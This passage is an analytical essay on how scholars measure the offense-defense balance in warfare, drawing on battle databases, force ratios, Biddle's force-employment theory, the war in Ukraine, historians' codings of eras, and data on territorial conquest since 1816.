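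The rule became politically important in the 1980s, when analysts argued over whether NATO could hold central Europe without nuclear weapons. Mearsheimer used it to argue that the Warsaw Pact could not win quickly, because it lacked the troops to reach three to one at enough points along the front. In 1988 the analyst Joshua Epstein objected that a fixed ratio leaves out how a battle develops. In his model, defenders who are losing too many troops fall back, which reduces their losses but gives up ground. He also cited figures showing that attackers had often won with far less than a three-to-one advantage. The figures came from a database of battles built by Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, and his Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO).

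Mearsheimer questioned Dupuy's data and replied that the 3:1 rule was about breakthrough battles between armies of similar quality, and that it described a likelihood rather than a law. The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) recounts that Dupuy defended his figures in the summer of 1989 and that the editors of *International Security* then ended the exchange.

Mearsheimer was right that averages over every kind of battle can't refute a claim about breakthroughs by equally good armies. But few recorded battles meet his conditions, too few to tell whether the minimum force ratio needed for a breakthrough rose or fell over the centuries.

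### What the battle databases show

The US Army commissioned Dupuy's database and then had its own analysts study it. Helmbold and Khan (1986), in *Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE)*, examined 601 battles fought between 1600 and 1973. Attackers won 74 percent of the battles in which they had more than three times the defender's troops, 58 percent of those between rough equals, and 48 percent of those in which they had less than two-thirds of the defender's numbers. Attackers had a three-to-one advantage in only 106 of the 598 battles with usable figures.

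If "overcome" means an even chance of winning, these results put Levy's minimum at about one or lower. Attack would then be at least as easy as defense, which hardly anyone believes. Dupuy attributed the results to attackers choosing when to fight. Outnumbered generals attack only if they have some other advantage, such as better troops or surprise, so most of the battles they would have lost never took place. Dupuy thought surprise could multiply an army's strength by 1.5 to 2.5. An attacker with surprise and 1.5 times the defender's numbers would then fight as if it had 2.25 to 3.75 times as many troops.

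The database could still show change over time if this selection distorted every period in about the same way. Attackers won 75 percent of the battles in the 17th century, 52 percent between 1850 and 1899, 58 percent between 1900 and 1939, and 66 percent from 1940 on. But the 17th century contributed only 48 battles, and Helmbold and Khan calculated that differences this large would arise by chance about 12 percent of the time with a constant true rate of about 61 percent.

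The share of battles won by attackers shows no reliable change after the introduction of the machine gun, the tank or the guided missile. The offense-defense balance may have been stable, or the selection effect may have hidden changes in it.

The Dupuy Institute, which continues Dupuy's work, has since compared battles from different periods. The table gives the percentage that attackers won, with the number of battles in parentheses. The first column includes the Civil War battles.

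| Attackers per defender | 1600–1900 | US Civil War | 1904–1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.99 | 54% (81) | 18% (11) | 42% (77) |
| 1.0 to 1.49 | 56% (71) | 36% (14) | 55% (150) |
| 1.5 to 1.99 | 63% (38) | 25% (12) | 59% (123) |
| 2.0 to 2.49 | 50% (16) | 50% (6) | 71% (56) |
| 2.5 to 2.99 | 57% (7) | none | 83% (53) |
| 3.0 to 3.49 | 100% (5) | 100% (1) | 69% (48) |

The Civil War is the cleanest comparison because both armies had similar weapons, doctrine and recruits, and West Point had trained most of their senior officers. Attackers did better as their numerical advantage grew, and won half the time when they outnumbered defenders by a little over two to one. They won about a third of the 49 battles, compared with more than 60 percent of the other 194 in the 1600–1900 sample. The rifled musket may have made attacking harder, or attackers elsewhere may more often have been the better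 army, an advantage that neither side had in the Civil War. Forty-nine battles are too few to show which explanation is right.

The effect of skill is clearest on the Eastern Front in 1943, where The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* (2019) reports German and Soviet attacks separately. Around Kharkov and Kursk, German attackers with 1.2 to 1.9 times the defenders' numbers failed 6 percent of the time. Soviet attackers failed half the time at ratios of 1.2 to 1.65, and 44 percent of the time at ratios of 1.9 to 2.9. Levy's minimum force ratio for an even chance of success was therefore below one for the Germans and well above one for the Soviets, in the same region and year. In France in 1944, where the Institute considers the armies about equally competent, attackers won all 42 battles in which they had at least 2.7 times the defenders' numbers.

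The same problem affects the fighting after 1945. Attackers in the Institute's postwar data most commonly had fewer troops than the defender, and they won 75 percent of those 20 battles. Most of the postwar battles come from the Arab-Israeli wars, in which Israel often attacked without a large advantage in numbers because it was confident that its troops were better. A historian who ignored this could easily mistake these wins for evidence that the jet age favored offense.

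The 2014 edition of a US Army manual nevertheless stated that defenders have historically had a better than even chance against an attacker with three times their strength, but none of the Institute's larger samples supports this.

### Errors and judgment calls

Helmbold and Khan's team recorded more than 400 problems while entering the data. The database listed the Brusilov offensive of 1916, a huge Russian attack on Austria-Hungary, as a stalemate, but it also listed the attacker as the winner, with a score of seven out of ten for achieving its mission. For the last phase of the battle of Iwo Jima, the database listed 32,000 Americans attacking 2,685 Japanese on a front of 1.8 kilometers, where few of the attackers could have fought at once.

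The Army paid HERO to correct its own work. Bader, Brinkerhoff and colleagues (1986), in *Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE) Data Enhancement Study (CDES)*, clarified whether each strength figure meant the troops present at the start, the average or the total with reinforcements. They also clarified whether "victory" meant a clear-cut result or the completion of a mission. About 200 more reports of inconsistencies were unresolved when time and money ran out.

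Decisions like these can change the results considerably. The Institute's data include three First World War attacks with force ratios slightly above three to one. It codes one as a victory and two as draws, although the attackers advanced in both draws. The success rate is 33 percent if draws count as failures and 100 percent if any advance counts as a success. In the modern sample, removing 102 probes and limited attacks raises the success rate of slightly outnumbered attackers from 42 to 52 percent. This 10-point increase is nearly as large as the 12-point gain that Helmbold and Khan associated with a three-to-one advantage.

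The original database also leaves out sieges of heavily fortified positions, although Levy's definition is about fixed defenses. It contains no battles from Korea or Vietnam, and most of its battles took place in Europe or North America in the 19th and 20th centuries.

### Losses on each side

The loss-exchange ratio is the attacker's losses divided by the defender's. Its median in Helmbold and Khan's data was almost exactly one, so attackers lost more troops than defenders in about half the battles.

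Attackers usually had more troops, so equal losses would mean that defenders were more effective per soldier. Suppose 15,000 soldiers attack 10,000 and each side loses 1,000. The average defender has caused 0.1 casualties and the average attacker 0.067, so each defender has been 1.5 times as effective. This relative effectiveness equals the loss-exchange ratio multiplied by the force ratio. In Helmbold and Khan's data, the geometric means (a kind of average suited to ratios) of these two ratios are about 0.88 and 1.59, and their product is 1.4. Defenders therefore typically caused about 40 percent more casualties per soldier than attackers did.

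Casualties per soldier are a better measure of the offense-defense balance than the success rate, because they adjust for the difference in the size of the two forces. They don't adjust for skill or for generals choosing which battles to fight. Some of the gap between attackers and defenders may also reflect crowding, since many soldiers in a large attacking force never get close enough to fire. Helmbold and Khan left plotting such quantities against the date of the battle for later work.

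A bigger problem is that defeat itself causes losses. A broken army leaves stragglers and prisoners behind, and the Institute counts the missing and captured along with the dead and wounded. Helmbold and Khan found that comparing the share of troops each side lost predicted the winner much better than the force ratio did, and they recommended this measure for comparing plans and equipment. But if defeat increases losses, the measure is partly a result of who won.

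Some military models rely on rules about losses that have little support. The Dupuy Institute found three versions of a rule for attackers who outnumber defenders three to one. In the first, the attacker loses three times as many troops as the defender; in the second, the same number; and in the third, a third as many. The first version, which the Institute attributes to the research organization RAND, was built into a model used at the US Army War College. Only one of 243 battles between 1600 and 1900 and one of 628 later battles came close to fitting it.

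### Ground gained

How fast an army advances seems directly relevant to Jervis's question of how easy it is to take land, but Levy objected that it also depends on how many troops each side has, on the terrain and on politics. The Dupuy Institute found that armies advance only a third to a half as fast in cities as elsewhere, so a period with more urban fighting would look like a shift toward defense even if weapons stayed the same. Politics limited the advance in 1991, when the American-led coalition stopped after 100 hours of ground fighting, with the Iraqi army in retreat, because its declared aim was to free Kuwait.

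A fast advance doesn't always mean the attack is going well, either. *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness* (Biddle 1989) recounts that the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz saw advantages in letting an invader advance. An attacker weakens as it moves forward because it has to garrison the territory it takes and protect ever longer supply lines. Eventually it has just enough strength left to defend itself, which is the best time for a counterattack. Measured in kilometers per day, the attacker would appear to be doing well until shortly before it lost.

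The historical records are also too rough to measure rates of advance. Helmbold and Khan did not try to analyze these, because the database gave the length of battles only to the nearest day and most battles lasted just a few days. If one army takes five kilometers in six hours and another takes the same distance in fourteen, both appear to have advanced five kilometers a day.

### Biddle's case for force employment

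Armies with similar weapons get very different results on all of these measures, and Biddle built a theory to explain why. His 1989 survey found three ideas about what gives an army offensive power: its share of "offensive" weapons, its numbers relative to the enemy or to the length of the front, and how both sides use their forces. Almost none of the writing on these ideas was precise enough to test. *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory* (Biddle 2001) proposed basing the theory on the third idea, which he called force employment. His 2004 book *Military Power* gives the full argument.

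Biddle argued that by 1918 firepower had become so deadly that troops in the open could not survive it for long. He called the methods that armies developed in response, such as dispersed attack and deep defense, the modern system. An army becomes more vulnerable each time weapons improve unless it masters these methods, which can limit the damage from weapons much newer than its own. According to a review also titled *Military Power* (2005), Biddle treats force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons, as being as important in deciding battles as numbers and the sophistication of weapons.

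Two of his main cases are battles whose outcomes differed from what technology would suggest. The first is the German breakthrough against the British in March 1918, when trenches and machine guns were thought to make breakthroughs impossible. German infantry followed a short, intense bombardment and bypassed strongpoints. The British had put too many troops too far forward and kept too few in reserve. The Germans advanced about 60 kilometers.

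In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British had more than 1,000 tanks, control of the air and far more troops than the Germans facing them. Their tanks crossed open ground in dense columns with too little infantry, against German defenses many kilometers deep. The British lost several hundred tanks and stopped after about ten kilometers.

The third case is the 1991 Gulf War, in which most observers credited American technology for the very low losses. Biddle thought the technology had such a large effect because the Iraqis made so many mistakes, such as digging poor positions and failing to post sentries far enough forward. He tested this with a computer simulation of one tank battle, 73 Easting. When the simulated Iraqis prepared their positions properly, American losses rose sharply even though the Americans had the same equipment.

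Biddle also used statistics on wars and battles since 1900, including a later version of the Army's battle database. The usual measures of national resources predicted the winner little better than a coin toss, and the technology of the period explained little about the results. Loss-exchange ratios varied more widely as the century went on, as he expected if better weapons mainly hurt armies that used poor methods. In 2012 the political scientists Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz tested the theory on their own data and also found that armies using the modern system were more likely to win.

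The Germans heavily outnumbered the British where they attacked in March 1918, so that case also fits the view that numbers decide battles. People who code an army's methods usually know whether it won, which makes it easy to find a shallow defense in an army that collapsed. The Dupuy Institute reports that Biddle himself judged the record of predictions based on force employment to be poor.

Even if Biddle overstated how much skill matters, its effect on battle results is a serious problem for using those results to track technology. Suppose skilled attackers win 80 percent of their battles and unskilled ones win 40 percent. If the skilled share of attackers rises from 30 to 60 percent, the overall success rate rises from 52 to 64 percent without any new weapon. To isolate the effect of technology, a researcher would have to compare equally skilled armies from different periods, but nobody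 has a good measure of skill that doesn't depend on battle results.

His theory also implies that a single figure for an era can be misleading. A new weapon might barely affect battles between skilled armies but make unskilled armies much easier to beat. Averaging the two effects would show a moderate shift toward offense that neither kind of army experienced.

### Ukraine since 2022

The war in Ukraine is a useful test because the same two armies have taken ground at very different speeds. Russia overran more than 100,000 square kilometers in the first weeks of its 2022 invasion, then withdrew from the north. That September, Ukraine attacked a thinly held part of the Russian line near Kharkiv and retook thousands of square kilometers in a few weeks. Ukraine's summer 2023 offensive ran into deep minefields and trenches and gained only a few hundred square kilometers in five months. Biddle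 argued that year that such differences came from how each side deployed and used its troops, since the weapons had changed much less.

The next two years fit his account less well. Russia was attacking for most of that time but took roughly 5,000 square kilometers in 2025, less than one percent of Ukraine. That is an average advance of 14 meters a day along a front of about 1,000 kilometers. The main Russian offensives advanced 15 to 70 meters a day, according to a January 2026 CSIS estimate, which is still slower than the British and French advance on the Somme in 1916.

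Ukraine was short of infantry in these years and held parts of its line with scattered outposts. In earlier wars, an attacker with more troops could have expected to break through such a line. Russia did not, most likely because small drones let a defender find and hit almost anything that moves near the front, so attackers can't gather troops or vehicles unseen. Biddle's supporters could reply that drones make cover and dispersal even more important, and that Russia has been bad at combining infantry, armor and artillery. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the rate of advance how much each contributed.

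The loss figures are no easier to interpret. CSIS put Russian casualties at about 1.2 million by the end of 2025 and Ukrainian casualties at 500,000 to 600,000, or 2 to 2.4 Russian casualties for each Ukrainian one. Around 400,000 of the Russian casualties occurred in 2025, about 80 for every square kilometer Russia gained that year. But the totals for the whole war include periods when Ukraine was attacking. They also reflect Russia's willingness to keep sending small groups of soldiers forward despite losses that many governments would not accept. Neither government publishes full figures for its own losses.

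The force ratio depends on where the troops are counted. In January 2025 President Zelensky said that Ukraine had 880,000 soldiers and that Russia had 600,000 in Ukraine, or about 0.7 attackers per defender. But Ukraine had to spread its troops across the whole country, as Zelensky pointed out, while Russia concentrated its own and often had a large numerical advantage where it attacked.

One way to separate the effects of skill from those of technology is to check whether both armies struggle when they attack. Around Kharkov and Kursk in 1943, German attacks usually succeeded and Soviet attacks often failed, which suggests a difference in skill. Ukraine in 2023 and Russia in 2024 and 2025 both advanced very slowly, which suggests a cause that affected both, such as drones and mines. Surprise could still produce a quick advance. In August 2024, Ukraine crossed into Russia's lightly defended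 Kursk region and took about 1,000 square kilometers in roughly two weeks.

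## Historians' verdicts on which eras favored attack

Battle records reflect both technology and skill, so most statistical tests of offense-defense theory start from a judgment about whether an era favored attack or defense. A researcher divides history into periods, labels each one using military historians' judgments, and checks whether the labels correlate with wars or alliances. This method, called expert coding, can cover centuries for which no budgets or reliable troop counts survive. But it works only if historians agree about each period and have good reasons for their verdicts.

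### Levy's survey

Levy checked the first condition in his 1984 review. He compared writers who had covered long stretches of European military history, including Quincy Wright, author of *A Study of War*, the British general and tank theorist J. F. C. Fuller, and the political scientist George Quester. Their verdicts were:

| Years | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1200–1450 | Defense |
| 1450–1525 | Offense |
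| 1525–1650 | Split |
| 1650–1740 | Defense |
| 1740–1945 | Mostly split |

Levy then counted the years from 1495, a common starting date for the modern system of great powers, to 1945. The writers agreed that offense had the advantage in 55 of these 450 years and defense in at most 130. At least 265 years, or 59 percent, were uncertain.

At least 140 of the uncertain years fall between 1740 and 1945, even though that period left far better records than the Middle Ages. It also includes the rifle, the railroad, the machine gun and the tank, the inventions whose effect on the balance people most want to know.

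A researcher who needs a label for every year has to decide how to code the uncertain ones, and that choice can determine the result. Suppose 10 wars began in the 55 offensive years, 20 in the 130 defensive years and 60 in the 265 uncertain years. Coding the uncertain years as offensive gives offensive eras 0.22 wars a year and defensive eras 0.15, which supports the theory that easy attack causes war. Coding them as defensive gives rates of 0.18 and 0.20, which contradicts the theory.

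Counts of how often the balance has changed are uncertain for the same reason. The periods historians agree on imply a shift toward offense around 1450 and a shift back between 1525 and 1650. After 1740, the number of shifts depends on the historian.

Eras are hard to classify partly because several things changed at once. Fearon asks whether the 19th century's great gains in army mobility outweighed the firepower of breech-loading rifles, and considers such questions almost impossible to answer from the technology alone. Writers can also agree on the facts but disagree on the verdict. After 1815, Europe's conservative governments gave up Napoleon's mass conscription and kept small armies. Van Evera concluded that this restored the power of the defense. Fearon concludes that it favored attack, because if every government knows how to raise a mass army, small standing armies give a large advantage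 to whichever state raises a mass army first.

### Why agreement can mislead

The verdict that defense had the advantage after 1650 has less independent support than the number of historians behind it suggests. Fearon, who extends the period to 1789, cites Wright, Michael Howard, Geoffrey Parker, Martin van Creveld, Gunther Rothenberg and Hans Delbrück for it, and adds that there are many others. All of them were impressed by the same fact, that sieges dominated the wars of the period. General histories also draw on the same specialist works and on one another.

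Suppose each of six historians has a 70 percent chance of being right about an era. If they judge independently, the chance that all six are wrong is less than one in a thousand. If the other five follow the first, that chance is 30 percent. Historians of the siege era partly followed one another, but nobody knows how much, so the chance that they are all wrong lies somewhere between these two figures.

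Historians also disagree about why defense was strong. Some credit better fortresses. Others point out that armies relied on mercenaries and pressed men, who might desert if allowed to forage unguarded, so invaders moved slowly and had to pay for their supplies. Van Creveld replied that these armies could march quickly but gained little by it while they still had fortresses to take. Howard stressed muskets and dated the defender's advantage from 1525, the start of a period on which the writers Levy cites disagree. A researcher studying technology would want to include the effects of muskets and fortresses but not of desertion, and a verdict that an era favored defense does not separate them.

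Most of the writers Levy compared judged an era mainly by how mobile its armies were, assuming that mobility helps attackers, though it often helps defenders as much. A retreating army can tear up the railroad behind it while using the rest of the network to bring up reinforcements. In September 1914 France moved troops by rail from its eastern border toward Paris in time to help stop the German advance on the Marne, while the Germans were marching far ahead of their railheads. Mearsheimer doubted that greater mobility favors the attacker even in tank warfare. Lieber's *Grasping the Technological Peace* examined railroads, modern artillery and small arms, tanks and nuclear weapons, and challenged the usual practice of labeling some offensive and others defensive.

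Finally, historians writing after 1918 know what machine guns did to infantry and can easily find warnings in earlier wars. But attack had done well in the wars Europeans had fought among themselves since 1815, and most of those wars were quick. Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866, and the wars of 1859, 1885 and 1912–13 also ended quickly after decisive battles. Fearon sees a lot of hindsight bias in the complaint that leaders before 1914 misread the evidence.

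### Frederick the Great and Napoleon

Historians disagree about whether defense kept its advantage from 1740, when Frederick the Great became king of Prussia and invaded Silesia. No important new weapon appeared that year. Frederick's infantry carried smoothbore muskets much like those of his enemies but could march and change formation faster. At Leuthen in 1757, he hid his army's march behind low hills, struck the Austrian flank and beat an army nearly twice the size of his own.

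Historians who see a shift toward offense in these years are mostly describing a well-drilled army under an unusually good general. Frederick himself did not think conquest had become easy. He wrote that even with the greatest advantages, a prince could hope only for "some small city on the frontier" or for land that was not worth the lives lost in taking it.

Military historians agree that Napoleon restored the power of the offense, though his muskets and cannon differed little from those of his opponents. Conscription gave him far more soldiers, and his armies marched faster because they found their own food. He also divided them into corps that could travel by separate roads and fight alone until the others arrived. In 1805 this let him surround an Austrian army at Ulm and, about six weeks later, crush a combined Austrian and Russian army at Austerlitz.

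Napoleon's opponents then copied him. By 1813 they were raising their own mass armies, and they defeated him at Leipzig that October. If his early victories had reflected a general advantage for attackers, such victories should not have become so much rarer once both sides fought the same way. Fearon makes this point about French nationalism in the 1790s, Prussian railroads in the 1860s and German tanks in the 1930s. In each case one state learned to exploit the development before the others did, which changed the balance of power rather than the offense-defense balance.

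The mass army outlasted Napoleon, though. Once all the great powers could raise one, any of them could hope to reach an enemy's capital after a battle or two, which had rarely been possible in the 18th century. So coding 1805 as a shift toward offense may be right if the offense-defense balance includes how states organize their armies, but it is wrong if the coding is meant to record only the effect of weapons. Most of the lists researchers use do not separate weapons from organization.

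### The belief in the offensive before 1914

The standard example of a mistaken belief about the balance comes from the years before the First World War. Van Evera (*The Cult of the Offensive*, 1984) argued that Europe's soldiers, politicians and publics increasingly thought attackers had the advantage, even as rifles, machine guns and barbed wire strengthened defense. They overlooked evidence from the American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War. Every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913, and Van Evera considered the belief behind these doctrines a principal cause of the war.

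The future French marshal Ferdinand Foch offered a mathematical proof that better firearms help the attacker. Suppose 2,000 men attack 1,000, and each man fires once a minute. The attackers then fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If new rifles let everyone fire ten times a minute, the attackers fire 10,000 more.

Foch's subtraction is correct, but he counted bullets fired instead of men hit. Suppose one bullet in 100 hits an entrenched defender, while five in 100 hit an attacker crossing open ground. At one shot a minute, 2,000 attackers hit 20 men and 1,000 defenders hit 50. At ten shots a minute, the attackers hit 200 and the defenders hit 500, so the defenders' lead grows from 30 to 300. Faster rifles widen the lead of whichever side is already hitting more men, which in 1914 was usually the entrenched side.

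Other officers argued that attacking raised morale enough to overcome firepower. The German writer Friedrich von Bernhardi accepted that defense was stronger on the battlefield but thought that offense was superior in the conduct of a war as a whole. German leaders also hoped that neutral states would give way to a strong attacker. Foreign Secretary Jagow expected the German fleet to make Britain hesitate to protect France, and Moltke, the chief of staff, hoped that Belgium would come to terms. These were beliefs about diplomacy, and they count as part of the offense-defense balance only under a definition as broad as Van Evera's.

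Many historians now doubt that leaders were so confident. Morgan-Owen (2025), in *Imagined War*, traces the idea of a "short war illusion" to a consensus of the 1970s and 1980s and finds no agreement among leaders on any side that the war would be short. Joffre, who commanded the French army, attacked in August 1914 largely to tie down German troops while Russia advanced in the east. Moltke left the Netherlands alone partly so that Germany could keep importing supplies through it if the war dragged on. The British Admiralty ordered warships that could not enter service before the middle of 1915. Some people in France and Russia did expect the war to end within four months of Britain joining it, but because Germany would lose its overseas trade.

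Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, went further, arguing that German leaders had no bold plan for a quick victory and went to war knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. 1914-1918-Online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021) describes such a plan, but attributes it to the recognition that Germany had to prevent a long war of attrition. *The 'Cult of the Offensive' Revisited* (2002) defends the soldiers' emphasis on morale as a reasoned response to modern firepower, since troops would need higher morale to keep advancing under heavier fire. The political scientist Jack Snyder, who had written one of the main studies of the pre-war doctrines, answered Lieber in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber 2008).

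The newer work mainly weakens the claim that everyone expected easy victories. Armies' plans still confirm that they preferred to attack, but a state can choose to attack without thinking that attack is easy. If German planners saw a 30 percent chance of winning by a fast offensive and a 10 percent chance in a long war against a richer coalition, they would attack even though they expected to fail. Their reason would be that the balance of power was moving against them, so a researcher who coded their doctrine as a belief in easy conquest would be wrong.

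Speeches and manuals are therefore weak evidence of what leaders believed. Officers also had to persuade conscripts to advance under fire, so they were unlikely to tell them that attacking was hopeless. Orders for ships, stocks of shells and secret war plans are better evidence, because mistakes in them can do a government serious harm. The generals' enthusiasm mattered only as far as politicians shared it or deferred to it, because, according to Morgan-Owen, civilians made the final decision for war in Germany, Britain and France.

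### The 1930s

The usual account of the 1930s is the reverse. Leaders remembered the trenches and expected defense to be strong, but tanks and aircraft had made attack easier, and almost nobody outside Germany noticed. France had spent heavily on the Maginot Line, and Britain and France both planned to hold out at first and win a long war. Fearon suggests that this confidence in defense may be one reason states failed to band together against Germany in time.

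The fall of France is weaker evidence than it seems that they were wrong about the technology. Analysts who said tanks gave offense the advantage in the 1930s often held that defense had the advantage in central Europe in the 1970s and 1980s, when both sides had thousands of better tanks. Fearon points out that if good use of tanks on both sides favored defense in 1980, it might have done so in 1935 as well. His test is whether Germany would have done just as well if its opponents had attacked first. If so, tanks and the methods for using them had made Germany stronger in general and had changed the offense-defense balance little, if at all.

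The same decade can therefore be coded in three defensible ways. Most leaders believed that defense had the advantage. Given the doctrines that armies actually used, Germany could attack with great success. If every army had used its tanks well, defense might have been stronger.

### Predicting decisions and predicting outcomes

Glaser and Kaufmann would accept only a coding of the offense-defense balance that assumes every state uses its weapons as well as possible. Fearon replies that the choice of coding should depend on the analyst's purpose, and evidence from the 1930s supports his view.

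An indicator meant to predict decisions should measure how each government perceives the balance. In September 1939, most of the German army was in Poland and France had a chance to attack in the west, but it made only a brief advance into the Saar before withdrawing. French leaders' faith in defense helps explain this, regardless of what tanks could actually do. Even a good measure of belief would predict decisions only roughly. Faith in the offensive was at its height from 1890, yet the great powers of Europe did not fight one another until 1914.

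An indicator used to predict outcomes should measure the actual balance. A forecast about a war next year should consider the forces and doctrines the two sides have, including their mistakes. A forecaster who did this could have foreseen the German breakthrough of May 1940. A forecast about a technology's effect over decades should consider the balance after all sides have learned to use it.

Historians' verdicts are poor measures of both the balance leaders perceived and the actual balance. They come too late to record what leaders believed at the time, and they mix the effects of weapons with those of good generals. Leaders' beliefs are also an unreliable guide to the actual balance because, as Fearon observes, leaders tend to expect the next war to resemble the last few. That expectation was correct for 18th-century princes, who expected sieges and fought them, but it fails after the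 balance shifts, which is when forecasters most need an accurate measure.

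## Territory changing hands in war

Historians judge whether an era favored offense or defense by its weapons, generals and results together. Looking only at the results avoids some of their disagreements. In a footnote to his 1984 dissertation, Van Evera suggested measuring the average share of warring states' territory that changes hands because of the war. A high average would mean that conquest was easy. Fearon points out that Van Evera endorsed this measure but never used it.

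Quincy Wright had a similar idea earlier, in *A Study of War*. He thought it difficult to compare attack and defense except through a historical audit of whether violence had "proved a useful instrument of political change" with the military technology of the time. His audit would cover political changes besides the transfer of land. For example, the American-led invasion of 2003 overthrew Iraq's government in about three weeks, so it would count as a military success regardless of what followed. It would score zero on Van Evera's measure because Iraq kept its borders.

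With either approach, researchers don't have to decide whether a tank is an offensive weapon, or whether 19th-century railroads helped attackers more than better rifles helped defenders, because the outcome of a war reflects the combined effect of all these technologies. Unfortunately, it also reflects the balance of power, military skill and politics.

### What an average can hide

The average share of territory that losers give up does not show how often losing states disappear. Suppose that in one period, nine of ten wars end with the old borders, and in the tenth the winner annexes the whole of the losing country. In another period, all ten losers give up a tenth of their land. The average loss is 10 percent in both periods, but one loser in ten disappears in the first, while every loser survives in the second. A researcher could tell the two periods apart by also reporting how often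 the loser gave up more than half its territory.

The average also depends on whose territory goes into the calculation, which Van Evera's wording leaves open. By the end of 2025 Russia held roughly 115,000 square kilometers of Ukraine, including Crimea, which it seized in 2014. That is about 19 percent of Ukraine but less than 1 percent of the two countries' combined territory, because Russia is so large.

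The average loss of territory also includes land that attackers lose. Germany started the Second World War in Europe and lost about a quarter of its 1937 territory, which raises the average even though the attack failed. More generally, Fearon observed that some innovations make stalemates rarer without helping attackers more than defenders. Suppose that 80 percent of wars used to end in stalemate, and that attackers and defenders each conquered the other side in 10 percent. After an innovation, 40 percent end in stalemate and each side conquers the other in 30 percent. The average loss of territory triples, from 20 to 60 percent, but attackers and defenders are still equally likely to win. By Fearon's definition, which compares the value of attacking with the value of defending, the offense-defense balance has not changed.

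He still preferred evidence from wars to classifying weapons, and proposed judging the balance from all the wars in an interval of about 50 years, because shorter intervals contain too few. He placed the boundaries at wars that completely surprised the people who fought them, such as the French Revolutionary Wars and the First World War. Historians can use this method, but it is too slow for forecasters. If the balance had shifted in 2020, the measure might not show it clearly until about 2070.

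The average also does not correct for relative power. In 1998 Van Evera proposed an alternative that does, the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources. But wars between equals are uncommon, and wars in which one side is determined to conquer the other completely are rarer still, so a researcher would have to estimate most of these probabilities without any cases to count.

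### Counting conquests since 1816

The standard list of land transfers is Correlates of War's *Territorial Change (v6)* (2019), which covers peaceful and violent changes from 1816 to 2018. For each transfer, it gives the territory, the gaining and losing sides, the date and the type. *Territorial Changes, 1816–1996* (Tir, Schafer and colleagues, 1998) sets out the rules for including cases. At least one party must be a state that the project recognizes, so the list omits land that two unrecognized kingdoms fought over.

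To calculate Van Evera's measure from this list, a researcher would have to match each violent transfer to a war, divide the area by the belligerents' territory, and then add the wars in which no land changed hands. Those wars are easy to forget because a dataset of territorial changes omits them. If no land changed hands in six of ten wars and the loser gave up a quarter of its territory in each of the other four, the correct average is 10 percent. Leaving out the six would give 25 percent.

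Most writers have used simpler totals. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argued that the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as an instrument of policy, brought the age of conquest to an end. Their figures, which appear in Gulf News' *Outlawing war, it actually worked*, show a very large decline:

| | 1816–1928 | Since the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Land seized per year | 114,088 square miles | 5,772 square miles |
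| Conquests per year | about 1.2 | 0.26 |
| A state's yearly chance of suffering a conquest | 1.33% | 0.17% |

Dividing the first row by the second gives about 95,000 square miles per conquest in the earlier period and 22,000 in the later one. Conquests became both rarer and smaller, each by a factor of more than four. Each state's risk fell partly because the world has about three times as many states as it had in 1928, which would have lowered the risk even if the number of conquests had stayed the same.

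The choice of periods also matters. According to *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, conquest in Hathaway and Shapiro's own data leveled off after the 1890s and then declined from decade to decade, but their long first period hides this. To illustrate with invented figures, if states had seized 140,000 square miles a year until 1899 and 39,000 a year from 1900 to 1928, the average for the whole period would be almost exactly the one in the table, but three-quarters of the decline would have come before the pact.

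An earlier decline would also have a simple explanation besides law or weapons. By the early 20th century, European empires had taken nearly all of Africa and much of Asia, leaving little to take without fighting another empire. The Economist charted the area each conqueror had gained since 1820, and the countries it named were Russia, Japan, Italy, France, Britain and the Ottoman Empire. Much of the land they took belonged to societies with far fewer modern weapons. Those conquests are much better evidence of the balance of power between empires and their victims than of how hard it was to attack an equal.

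The disappearance of whole states follows a similar pattern. Fazal's *State Death* found that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. Before the Second World War, a state disappeared about every three years, but violent state deaths have almost stopped since then. However, Fazal counts some violent deaths that did not involve annexation. Her *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) includes some occupations, such as those that followed the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, even though the United States wanted to replace the governments, not move the borders.

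Location explains some of these state deaths better than military technology. *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* describes the fate of buffer states, which lie between more powerful rivals. Poland's neighbors divided it several times, Korea fell in 1905 and Estonia in 1940. Estonia gave in to a Soviet ultimatum without a war, so it would not appear in Van Evera's average. Neither would the Sudetenland, which Czechoslovakia handed to Germany in 1938 under threat of attack. A victim may give up its land without fighting when conquest looks easy enough, so a measure that covers only wars will miss the clearest cases.

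### Smaller seizures since 1945

Earlier studies had found that conquest fell sharply after 1945 and almost stopped after 1975. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) collected new data and agreed that attempts to conquer whole states had become rare, but found that attempts to take part of a state were much more common than those studies had recognized.

The way states take territory also changed. Before 1945, a state that wanted land often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, states have more often used a fait accompli, in which they seize a small area quickly and hope that the owner will accept the loss rather than fight. They have increasingly chosen places with few people and no garrison. The risk is that the owner fights back, as Britain did, successfully, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982. The islands had about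 1,800 inhabitants and a few dozen British marines, and Argentina's rulers did not expect Britain to send a fleet 13,000 kilometers to retake them.

Altman's 2026 book extends the data to 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"*. That is about 1.6 a year, six times the postwar rate in Hathaway and Shapiro's figures. The two rates are compatible because Altman includes failed attempts, very small areas and the years between the world wars. But a reader who saw only one of them could conclude either that conquest had nearly ended or that it was routine.

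These small seizures are hard to interpret as evidence about the offense-defense balance. Van Evera predicted that faits accomplis would be more common when offense has the advantage, because security is then scarce and winning a dispute matters more. On his theory, the fact that this tactic has spread since 1945 would suggest a shift toward offense, while the fact that conquests have shrunk would suggest a shift toward defense. Probably neither inference is safe, because a state that lands troops on an undefended island has avoided the defender's army, so its success is weak evidence of how hard that army would have been to beat.

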